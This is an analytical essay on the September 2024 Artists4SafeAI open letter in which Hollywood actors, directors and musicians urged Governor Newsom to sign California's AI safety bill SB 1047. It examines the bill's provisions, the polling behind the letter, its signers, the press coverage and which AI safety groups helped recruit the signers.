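# Artists4SafeAI: the Hollywood open letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047

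## The bill on the governor's desk and Hollywood's part in the fight before the letter

On 24 September 2024, more than 125 actors, writers, directors and musicians published an open letter on the website Artists4SafeAI, asking Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047. The bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, dealt with the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Newsom vetoed it five days later.

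SB 1047 concerned a handful of very expensive AI systems and the chance that one of them might help somebody kill a great many people. Film stars were unlikely campaigners for such a bill, though performers had been fighting over AI since their strike in 2023. By the time the letter appeared, their union had already written to Newsom in favor of SB 1047, and he had just signed two other AI bills that the union had campaigned for.

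### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied only to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the operation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

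The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered losses on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a serious crime when committed by a person, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

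A developer's duties began before training. The company had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol, which it then had to publish with redactions. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the company had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The company would also have to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

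The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The company could also face damages and court orders. The bill also barred companies from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and it covered warnings about a dangerous model even if the employer had broken no law.

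The last notable part of the bill was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups cheap access to computing power. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "established" CalCompute, which is an overstatement. The enrolled text only created a consortium to draw up a framework for such a cluster, and only if the Legislature funded that work in a later budget.

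In California an outside organization can co-sponsor a bill, which means that it formally backs the bill and helps the author to draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit under the researcher Dan Hendrycks that works on catastrophic risks from AI.
- Economic Security California Action is an advocacy group whose director, Teri Olle, presented the fight as one against the money and influence of the tech industry.
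- Encode Justice is a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation.

Accounts of the vote differ on the Senate figure, and the Senate's two votes are easy to confuse. According to the official history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate passed an early version by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly amended the bill five times over the summer and passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists another 15 members as not voting. On 29 August the Senate approved the amended bill, the version Newsom received, by 30 to 9.

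SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the 30th to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law without his signature (Sage Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge on regulation*, Fortune).

### The two camps

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against the bill, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*. The startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned even harder, as did some of the most prominent Democrats in California's congressional delegation, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles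 Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

Eight business and policy groups made the opponents' case more soberly in a joint letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that developers cannot control what others do with a general-purpose tool, so the law should target the people who misuse it. They called the harms theoretical, since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but considered the compliance costs certain. They also argued that because large buyers of cloud computing negotiate their own prices, a threshold based on the "average market price" would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. They dismissed CalCompute, which might have won over some researchers,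 as "a mere feasibility study".

Opponents' best argument was probably their warning that the bill would devastate open-source AI. An open-source developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone can then download and alter them. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care over "derivatives" too, including unmodified copies and copies whose safeguards someone had removed. This duty covered even copies the developer no longer controlled, which were exempt from the bill's shutdown requirement. A company might respond by keeping its largest models private, which would hurt the startups and academics who build on free models, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

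Supporters answered in a letter, reported by TIME, that the bill covered only the largest models, that the big developers had already promised to do much of what it required, and that the rules in Europe and China were stricter. ASIS International reported in *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that turned existing promises into law. Wiener answered the warning that companies would leave the state by saying that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they had their offices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the threat to leave "just theater".

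The $100 million floor is a good reply to the claim that SB 1047 would bury startups in paperwork. It is a weaker reply to the objection about open source, because it does nothing for a small developer who depends on a large one's decision to publish its model. Supporters could point out that the bill required companies to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and that a court would compare a company's precautions with those of its peers. It is hard to know how much that would have reassured the lawyers of a company about to release its weights.

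Anthropic's position deserves some weight because the company expected to be among the few that the law would bind. After the Legislature amended the bill in response to its complaints, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk and the service workers' union SEIU. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed their own letter supporting it in early September. The split over the bill did not follow party lines. Musk sided with labor unions and feminist groups, while Pelosi opposed the bill along with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Donald Trump.

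### Why performers were already involved

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America and SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, went on strike. The studios' plans for AI were a major point of dispute. Actors particularly feared digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face or voice that a studio could use in place of the person. They won a contract that requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a replica and to pay for its use.

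A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so in 2024 SAG-AFTRA pressed for similar rules in state law and won two bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836. As the union describes AB 2602, a contract may not let a digital replica replace a performer's own work unless it describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and a lawyer or union represented the performer in the negotiation. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a deceased performer's voice or likeness, and removes old exemptions for film and television. Newsom signed both bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters on 17 September, with its president, Fran Drescher, beside him. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said nobody should have to fear becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet".

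SB 1047 did not regulate digital replicas, deepfakes or copyright. Deepfakes appear only in the summary that the Legislature's lawyers put at the front of the bill, in a description of an existing law. A studio would not have violated SB 1047 by cloning an actor's voice without asking, nor would an AI company by training its model on screenplays without paying the writers.

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047. The Verge first published the union's letter on 11 September, a day after the union had appealed to its members on X for support. The union's leaders accurately described the bill's purpose as testing and safeguards against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the making of bioweapons. But to explain why performers should care, they cited harms to their own members, including deepfake pornography made without consent and stolen likenesses. They wrote that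 the union "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and called the bill "a measured first step".

That is a gap in the argument, because the first step would not have led toward solving either problem they named. The Verge's reporter noticed it too, and guessed that the union saw strategic value in joining the coalition while it pursued its own concerns through other bills. The replica bills were still awaiting Newsom's signature then. Drescher's remarks at the signing a week later suggest a broader motive. She described AI as a threat to "workers in all fields", and said that no technology should enter society without "extreme caution". That view would give her a reason to support SB 1047 whether or not it protected actors.

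The National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, also joined the fight, and The Verge published their letters alongside the union's. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, had worked against nonconsensual deepfakes before, and told The Verge she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

Voice actors followed on 19 September with a letter from NAVA (2024), the National Association of Voice Actors. It opens in the name of "the undersigned organizations" but has only two signatories: Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, and Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill on transparency about the data that companies use to train generative AI. AB 2013 was much closer to the usual concerns of voice actors, whose recordings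 can end up in such data. They made a general case for SB 1047, arguing that the industry had failed to regulate itself, that the bill was already a compromise, and that the choice between regulation and innovation was a false one.

### Newsom before the letter

Newsom signed the replica bills the same day he first spoke at length in public about SB 1047. On stage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he mentioned that he still had 38 AI bills to decide on. In remarks that Lazzaro quotes from TechCrunch, he said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". He worried about SB 1047's outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", which was the strongest part of the opponents' argument.

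But Newsom told the Los Angeles Times right before he went on stage that he had not made up his mind, according to The Verge. His office gave reporters from both outlets the same stock sentence about evaluating the measure on its merits. Newsom was more candid with the Los Angeles Times, saying that SB 1047 had "divided so many folks" and was one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and on how persuasive that person is.

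## The letter: its argument, its signers and its press coverage

The artists published their letter six days before Newsom's deadline to decide on SB 1047, and a week after he said his decision might depend on who called him last. Their arguments were partly about AI and partly about Newsom himself, and mostly about Newsom by the end of the letter.

### The argument

The artists began by thanking Newsom for the two digital replica laws. "We are genuinely grateful for that," they wrote, in the text that Deadline, a film industry news site, quoted at length. The thanks were polite but also practical, because Newsom had just held a signing ceremony at the performers' own union and could reasonably have thought that he had done his part for them on AI. The most detailed account of the letter is Garrison Lovely's story for The Verge, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety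 bill* (2024). An anonymous person in touch with the artists told Lovely that some of them felt that "Newsom has played them", and that he had signed the smaller bills as cover for vetoing the "big one". Others trusted him to sign the bill.

Most reporters quoted the next sentence: "This bill is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." It describes SB 1047 accurately, and more candidly than the union's letter of two weeks earlier, which had brought up deepfakes and stolen likenesses. But it also took the artists outside their expertise, since actors know a good deal about what a cloned voice does to an actor's career but have no particular knowledge of biological weapons.

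The artists relied on people who might know the risks, citing a letter in which AI company employees had written that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The artists wrote that SB 1047 "would implement the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for", which was fair because the employees had endorsed the bill.

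This is the only step I would call evidence about the danger itself. It is testimony rather than data, but it has some weight because the employees had inside knowledge of the technology and some of them were asking the state to regulate their own employers. The artists claimed slightly more than the employees had, however. They wrote that the worst dangers of AI had already stopped being "the stuff of science fiction", while the employees had written "may soon". The difference mattered because Newsom had asked at Dreamforce which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He could have believed everything in the employees' letter and still considered the risks it described hypothetical.

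The artists responded that "billionaire opponents" of the bill dismissed these concerns as fantastical, while many leading engineers, academics and policymakers did not. Some opponents were billionaires, and some did dismiss the concerns. But their wealth did not make them wrong about open-source software, and their warning about it was the objection Newsom himself had repeated.

The rest of the letter's argument was political. The artists wrote that the bill had passed "with overwhelming majorities" in both houses and that 77 percent of Californians approved of it. "Why would the Governor not sign it into law?" they asked. The majority was a little less than overwhelming in the Assembly, where the bill's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The large majorities made a veto more awkward to explain, but they gave Newsom no new reason to think the bill was good,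 since he already knew the tally when he told reporters he was undecided.

The artists then wrote that most of them lived in California and told Newsom, "We are your supporters. We voted for you." They wanted "to continue to believe" that he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The word "continue" contains a polite threat. Newsom was in his second and last term as governor, so the artists could not vote him out, but he was widely expected to seek higher office, and a Democrat who runs for president needs Hollywood's money and goodwill.

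The signers were careful not to sound opposed to AI, and wrote that they believed in its "dazzling potential" for good. They also presented the bill to Newsom as a chance for California to set a "practical and positive example" for the country and the world. MLex, a news service for people who follow regulation professionally, quotes this passage in *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024).

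### The 77 percent

The poll figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), based on interviews with 800 likely voters between 18 and 22 May. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned it. Respondents got a one-paragraph description of "the proposal", under which companies building the most powerful AI systems would have to test them before release. If a test showed that somebody could use a system to cause a catastrophe, such as a blackout or an attack with a biological weapon, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it did not.

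The paragraph contained no argument against the proposal and no mention of cost. Even so, nearly a quarter of people did not support it. Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 73 percent among both Republicans and independents.

I think the figure's age is a smaller problem than its one-sided wording. Binder's interviewers had finished before the Assembly began amending the bill, so the artists were reporting approval of a May summary when they claimed in September that people approved of the bill on Newsom's desk. However, the summary still fits the final text reasonably well.

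Supporters had a newer poll with much the same weakness. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gave 1,136 registered voters a nearly identical description of the bill from 11 to 13 September and found 78 percent in favor. Asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no option for the undecided, 80 percent chose "sign it". The sample was national, so it provides little evidence of Californians' views. Economic Security Project Action, the advocacy group that paid for the poll, put the 80 percent figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

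Opponents had promoted a more slanted poll. In August the California Chamber of Commerce publicized a survey of 1,005 likely voters by the firm Bold Decision, which found 28 percent for the bill and 46 percent against. In the questionnaire, which appears in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years before they heard anything about SB 1047. They then read that the bill would create a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and would make "small startup companies" pay "potentially" tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". They also read that some people feared companies would leave the state. The claim about small startups was largely untrue, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

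Senator Wiener called the poll question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". (A push poll asks questions meant to change opinions rather than measure them.) A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. A Democratic strategist who was not involved with the bill told The American Prospect it was surprising that opposition reached only 46 percent after such a question.

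The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, had drawn criticism for its own polls on the bill. The best test of public support came when its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a skeptic of AI regulation. Their main question described the bill's requirements, then gave the opponents' case, that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, relied on this poll in his account of the campaign, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*.

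Ball's involvement changed AIPI's results very little. AIPI's *Poll* of early August, which the institute had worded alone, had found 65 to 25. That suggests the institute's earlier questions were less slanted than its critics thought, though it got 70 percent in another poll later that month.

Support appeared to weaken as the joint questionnaire went on. After a longer list of arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups in each camp, the split was 48 to 33, so a lead of 37 points had shrunk to 15. These questions asked which side people agreed with, which is not quite the same as asking whether they supported the bill.

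The artists were right that most Californians favored SB 1047, at least once someone had explained it to them, but wrong to put the figure at 77 percent. The joint poll, which was under way ten days before the letter appeared, would have made a better argument. Its figure was lower, but it showed that voters backed the bill by more than two to one even after hearing the case against it.

### The signers

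The directors and producers who signed included J.J. Abrams, *Grey's Anatomy* creator Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Judd Apatow and Adam McKay. McKay had directed *Don't Look Up*, a satire about people who ignore an approaching comet. The actors included Mark Ruffalo, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal, Mahershala Ali, Jessica Chastain, Alec Baldwin and Ron Perlman. The Los Angeles Times listed Ruffalo, Gordon-Levitt and Rhimes, and other outlets confirm that all three signed.

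Fewer musicians signed, or those who did got less attention for it. The press named the songwriter Diane Warren and the singer Grimes. Grimes is a former partner of Elon Musk, who also supported the bill.

The last group of signers came from SAG-AFTRA and included Fran Drescher, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and the union's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher. All three appear with Newsom in SAG-AFTRA's photograph of the signing of the replica bills, taken a week earlier. Lovely also counted 12 members of the union's national board among the signers, including Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. The letter was formally separate from the union's own, but at least 15 of its signers, roughly one in eight on the day of publication, had a leading role in the union.

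Published counts of the signers vary. The Washington Post reported "more than 120", while the Los Angeles Times, The Verge and MLex all reported more than 125. These figures are compatible, and the difference could be due to rounding or a list that was still growing that Tuesday. Five days later the bill's co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" in their statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Most likely, people had kept signing. But the co-sponsors were listing artists who supported the bill and did not mention the letter, so their total may include some who had backed the bill in another way. "More than 125" is the safe number for the letter as Newsom first received it.

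Several of the signers had earlier ties to Newsom. In 2021 his opponents forced a special election on whether to remove him from office, and Hollywood figures supported him, including signers Ruffalo, Hamill, Rhimes, Abrams and the actor Alyssa Milano. Abrams also gave $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. Fonda campaigned alongside Newsom against oil drilling, and in 2022 he inducted DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame.

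The bill's opponents also had useful connections. Alexander points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who helped organize the industry against the 2021 recall and gave $200,000 to that effort. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. If Newsom was considering who had helped him in 2021, a $32,400 donation would not have decided the matter.

### Videos and a personal letter

By Lovely's count, at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members, including Gordon-Levitt, Ruffalo, Milano, Astin and Piper Perabo, had posted on social media in support of the bill before the letter came out. The bill's sponsors were encouraging such posts on a web page headed *Help spread the word!*, where they asked creators and influencers to film themselves calling on Newsom to sign. They said 30 seconds would do and offered talking points or a draft script.

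The videos were less precise than the letter about what the bill would do. Ruffalo warned in an Instagram post that AI could aid terrorist attacks, steal jobs and create deepfakes, and told Newsom, "Don't bow to the billionaires." Only the first of these dangers had much to do with SB 1047. The comedian Adam Conover, by contrast, told viewers that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but he still supported the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them.

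After the veto, Ball wrote in a passage Alexander quotes that the actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI", that some even dismissed it, and that they were united by a general dislike of the technology. Conover's video fits that description fairly well, but Astin's conduct does not. On the afternoon of the 24th, Astin published his own detailed letter to Newsom, in which he mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration. He argued that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them. Lovely's anonymous contact also said that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and had opinions about particular provisions, though this is the word of one unnamed person who is on friendly terms with them.

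With more than 125 signers, I suspect that some had read the bill and some hadn't. Alexander drew a similar distinction between the two Hollywood letters. The union's letter seemed to him to come from people who would support almost any law against AI, while the artists seemed more specifically concerned with the gravest risks.

### The coverage

The Los Angeles Times treated the letter as local political news. Its reporter, Wendy Lee, led with the names, explained the bill in a few sentences and included the opponents' views. She noted that many of the signers were vocal Democrats who lived in California. She also quoted Gordon-Levitt's revision of Silicon Valley's motto about moving fast and breaking things: "Move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything."

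The Washington Post ran the headline "Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill". In the passage reproduced on the National Organization for Women's page of the same title, the Post grouped the artists with the actors' union and the feminist groups that had written to Newsom earlier, which would have given readers the impression of a widening coalition. Deadline, writing for industry readers, quoted more of the letter than other outlets did, under photographs of Fonda, Rhimes and Pascal, and linked the letter to the replica laws.

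The Daily Dot, an internet culture site, obscured the letter's main message. *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) opens with the laws against political deepfakes that Newsom had signed the week before, presents SB 1047 as the next in line, and attributes the actors' interest to the threat deepfakes pose to their work, though it also quotes the artists' statement that the bill was not about protecting artists. The article says California already requires AI developers to "develop a coordinated plan" against deepfakes. That phrase seems to come from the summary of existing law at the front of the bill, but the summary assigns the job to a state official, not to developers. Ruffalo's video had also mentioned deepfakes, so the focus on them was not entirely the reporter's mistake.

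Lovely, who had also written The American Prospect's critical account of the industry's lobbying, saw a power struggle between California's two best-known industries. He was the reporter who looked up the signers' donations and past favors. He also made the largest claim for the letter, calling it part of "the first organized celebrity effort" for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests. His main evidence was SAG-AFTRA's support for the bill. The union was tracking 18 other AI bills that year, most on matters such as replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and according to Lovely it had never before backed an AI bill unrelated to its industry.

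That is good evidence about the union but weaker evidence about celebrities in general, since Lovely did not survey earlier campaigns. The claim is still plausible, because the 2023 strikes and the replica bills were about performers' own work, and the earlier Hollywood letters for SB 1047 had come from a union and a trade association. "We're the canaries in the coal mine," Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor and member of the union's board, told Lovely. He thought performers' concern about their own work had led to the broader concern about AI, because they had met AI early, in their contract talks, and had seen how much it would change for everybody.

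## Who organized the letter, and its ties to AI safety groups

Neither The Verge nor the Los Angeles Times named an organizer when the letter came out. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the Center for AI Safety, but only as a supporter of the bill. The bill's co-sponsors are now known to have helped celebrities campaign for it, and the founder of one co-sponsor, Encode Justice, says her side worked hard to bring in Hollywood actors. It is still unknown who set up the Artists4SafeAI website, who paid for it, and whether it had any staff. The only account of who wrote the letter comes from an anonymous source.

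### What the co-sponsors put in writing

The strongest evidence is the co-sponsors' own campaign page for creators and influencers, *Help spread the word!* The co-sponsors wrote there that Newsom had two weeks left to decide, which dates the text to about mid-September. They offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on finished videos, and asked everyone who made a video to tell other influencers about the campaign.

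A celebrity could therefore have got nearly everything needed to make a video, except the camera, from the co-sponsors. Nobody knows how many celebrities used this help. Adam Conover probably didn't follow a script closely, since an AI safety group is unlikely to have advised him to call much of the talk about a robot uprising "BS". The offer covered only videos, and the co-sponsors' page did not mention a letter from artists.

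They did supply wording for letters from the general public. Another page on their site, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, has a model message to Newsom with a blank for the sender's name. Its main argument is that other industries already have to test dangerous products, and that nobody should trust tech companies to regulate themselves. None of its sentences appear in the passages of the artists' letter that the press quoted. This is only weak evidence that the artists wrote their own text, because a professional drafting it for them would probably not have copied a form letter either.

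The artists borrowed one figure from the co-sponsors, the 77 percent from a poll that one co-sponsor had commissioned. But the figure was already public, so the letter's writer could have got it elsewhere.

A publicist or campaigner also seems to have briefed the press in advance. On the day the letter was published, the Los Angeles Times had written statements from Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Lovely's story, which appeared just after 5 p.m. New York time, had comments from Adam McKay, Joely Fisher and Jason George. This need not have been a co-sponsor's work, because actors have their own publicists and SAG-AFTRA's leaders signed the letter.

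Five days later the Center for AI Safety was openly handling the actors' interviews. In their statement on the veto, the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed supporters available for interviews and gave one contact at the Center for all of them. Five were from Hollywood: Ruffalo, George, Joely Fisher, Sean Astin and Frances Fisher, an actor on the union's national board. At least four of the five had signed the letter. The statement came out on the day of the veto, so the co-sponsors had probably been in touch with the actors beforehand.

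This is the closest documented link between the signers and an AI safety group, and it is fairly ordinary. The same contact was arranging interviews with Yoshua Bengio, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and former OpenAI employees, and arranging an interview with someone is little reason to think the Center organized their views. The press list is also dated 29 September, five days after the letter was published, so it can't establish who had the idea for the letter.

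The Center for AI Safety has not said the letter was its idea. It listed the Los Angeles Times story among its press coverage, but any supporter of the bill might have done that. In their review of 2024, the Center's staff counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters and wrote that the coalition "came together". If they had assembled the artists themselves, they would probably have claimed more credit, since organizations write annual reviews partly for that purpose.

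### Encode and the recruiting of actors

Dean Ball, a critic of the bill and the Mercatus Center researcher who helped write the joint poll, was the first to claim that Encode Justice recruited the actors. In "What Comes After SB 1047?", a post in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, he wrote that late in the fight over the bill Encode Justice had "recruited more than one hundred members" of SAG-AFTRA "to the cause". Astral Codex Ten reproduces the passage.

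Ball gave no source there and did not mention the letter. He probably meant it, because his number is close to the number of signers, but the signers also included directors and songwriters, who may not have belonged to the actors' union. On its own, his claim would be the weakest evidence in the record, because it came without a source from an opponent making a point.

Speaking to 80,000 Hours about the SB 1047 campaign, Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode Justice (now Encode) in 2020 at age 15, said "we" had put much effort into "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and into coordinating letters of support from different groups. Encode's *80,000 Hours Podcast* (2026) page dates the interview to late May 2026.

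Revanur's statement is the best evidence on recruitment because she was running one of the organizations involved. But she did not name the artists' letter, and by "letters of support" she could have meant the union's letter and others like it. By "we" she might have meant Encode or all three co-sponsors, since she had just been talking about co-sponsoring the bill. The interviewer had also asked whether Encode's advocacy had made a difference, which gave her a reason to play up its work.

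Still, Ball, who criticized the recruiting, and Revanur, who presented it as an achievement, agree that it happened. Others at Encode have also treated the celebrities as part of their success. Sunny Gandhi led Encode's work on the bill, and his biography, Tech Policy Press' *Sunny Gandhi*, names Ruffalo alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk in the "unlikely coalition" that supported the bill. Encode probably helped recruit many of the signers.

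Encode may have found it easy to recruit signers, because SAG-AFTRA had already asked its members to support the bill, as The Verge reported, and the union's leaders signed the letter. Some of the members Ball credits Encode with recruiting may have signed because of their union's request. Encode's work is also hard to separate from that of the Center for AI Safety. Nathan Calvin, who spoke for the Center's Action Fund on the day of the veto, later became Encode's general counsel.

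### Who wrote it

The letter's writer has not been publicly named. According to Lovely, it was one of the signers, which he called "a sign of genuine enthusiasm". His source was the anonymous person in touch with the celebrities, who did not want to be named because the bill was so controversial. The source knew what some of the actors were calling the bill in private, and so was in a good position to know who wrote the letter. But someone that close to the celebrities may well have been working on the campaign, and would then have wanted the letter to look spontaneous.

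Lovely may not have been a neutral judge of his source either. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Lovely in a footnote as an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems. The story may still be true, but it rests on a single unnamed source.

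The story fits Revanur's account of recruitment. She told 80,000 Hours that Encode now prefers to bring together groups that already have their own views and let them speak, without "putting words in their mouth". She was describing Encode's later methods, but the artists' letter could have worked the same way, with an actor or director writing the text and Encode helping to find signatories.

The organizers may not have had to seek out at least one signer, Gordon-Levitt. Alexander calls him "a long-time effective altruist", without citing a source, and adds that he is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development Until Safety Standards Are Met* reports that he later signed a petition to stop the development of superintelligence until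 proper safeguards exist, which is consistent with a serious interest in the subject.

### Did the actors simply dislike AI?

Ball was more interested in what kind of allies the actors would be than in who had recruited them. He thought they would support anything that "hurts AI", whether or not it made a catastrophe less likely, because they disliked AI and technology in general.

Conover is the best example for Ball's side, because he scoffed at part of what worries AI safety researchers and endorsed their bill anyway. But his complaint was about the billionaires who run the industry, and that distrust of their companies is different from disliking AI itself.

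Most of the other signers who gave their reasons said something similar. McKay complained to Lovely about "massive for-profit tech companies with very little government oversight". Ruffalo asked in the Los Angeles Times for "a modicum of oversight". Mark Hamill, whose post The Daily Dot quotes, wanted to make sure "tech serves the people". Joely Fisher told Lovely that guardrails on Big Tech would not stifle innovation.

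The difference matters to Ball's argument because people who hate AI will want another restriction after every one they win, while people who distrust AI companies might be content with audits and whistleblower protections. SB 1047 included both of those measures.

Jason George's concerns were closer to those of the researchers. He compared Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, as portrayed in Christopher Nolan's film. "I'm not afraid of AI," he told Lovely, adding that he just wanted guardrails on it.

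It is harder to judge how much the actors knew about catastrophic risk. Their public statements can't settle the question, because the co-sponsors were handing out talking points at the time. Lovely's source said that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill, but reading it wouldn't have taught them whether an AI model could really help someone make a biological weapon. Alexander thought the letter showed a specific interest in the gravest risks, but if a single signer wrote it, it is better evidence of that person's interests than of the other signers'.

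Ball was probably right about some of the signers and wrong to describe them all that way. Revanur has since given his view some support in describing the coalition that Encode helped assemble in 2025 and 2026 against federal attempts to override state AI laws. She said it included Hollywood actors "who want to protect their likeness from voice cloning" and that its members had "very different terminal goals", which she considers a strength.

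### The argument over allies

Ball was replying to a question some of the bill's supporters had begun to ask after the veto. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, wondered on X whether people worried about AI catastrophe should now join a "popular front" to campaign for one large bill that combined SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

Ball thought this might work but hoped they wouldn't try it. He saw the AI safety movement as broadly in favor of science and technology, and so a long-term friend of people like himself. If it joined with unions and campaigners against misinformation, he warned, it could become "just another generic left-wing cause", which could lead to rules for every use of AI. California might, for example, demand impact assessments for all "high stakes" uses, a term that he said "often means practically everything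 valuable".

Ball instead proposed splitting SB 1047 into parts and looking for agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. He supported transparency himself, saying on a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that making companies open about their safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry".

Alexander replied that members of a coalition do not have to agree on everything, and pointed out that the United States and its allies had worked with some unsavory socialists to defeat the Nazis. He was also pleasantly surprised that two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, had supported the bill. He thought the fight had shown their readers that people worried about AI catastrophe were not stooges of the tech industry. The *Jacobin* example is weaker than it looks because Lovely wrote its article. Alexander admits this,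 but he still took the magazine's decision to publish it as a good sign.

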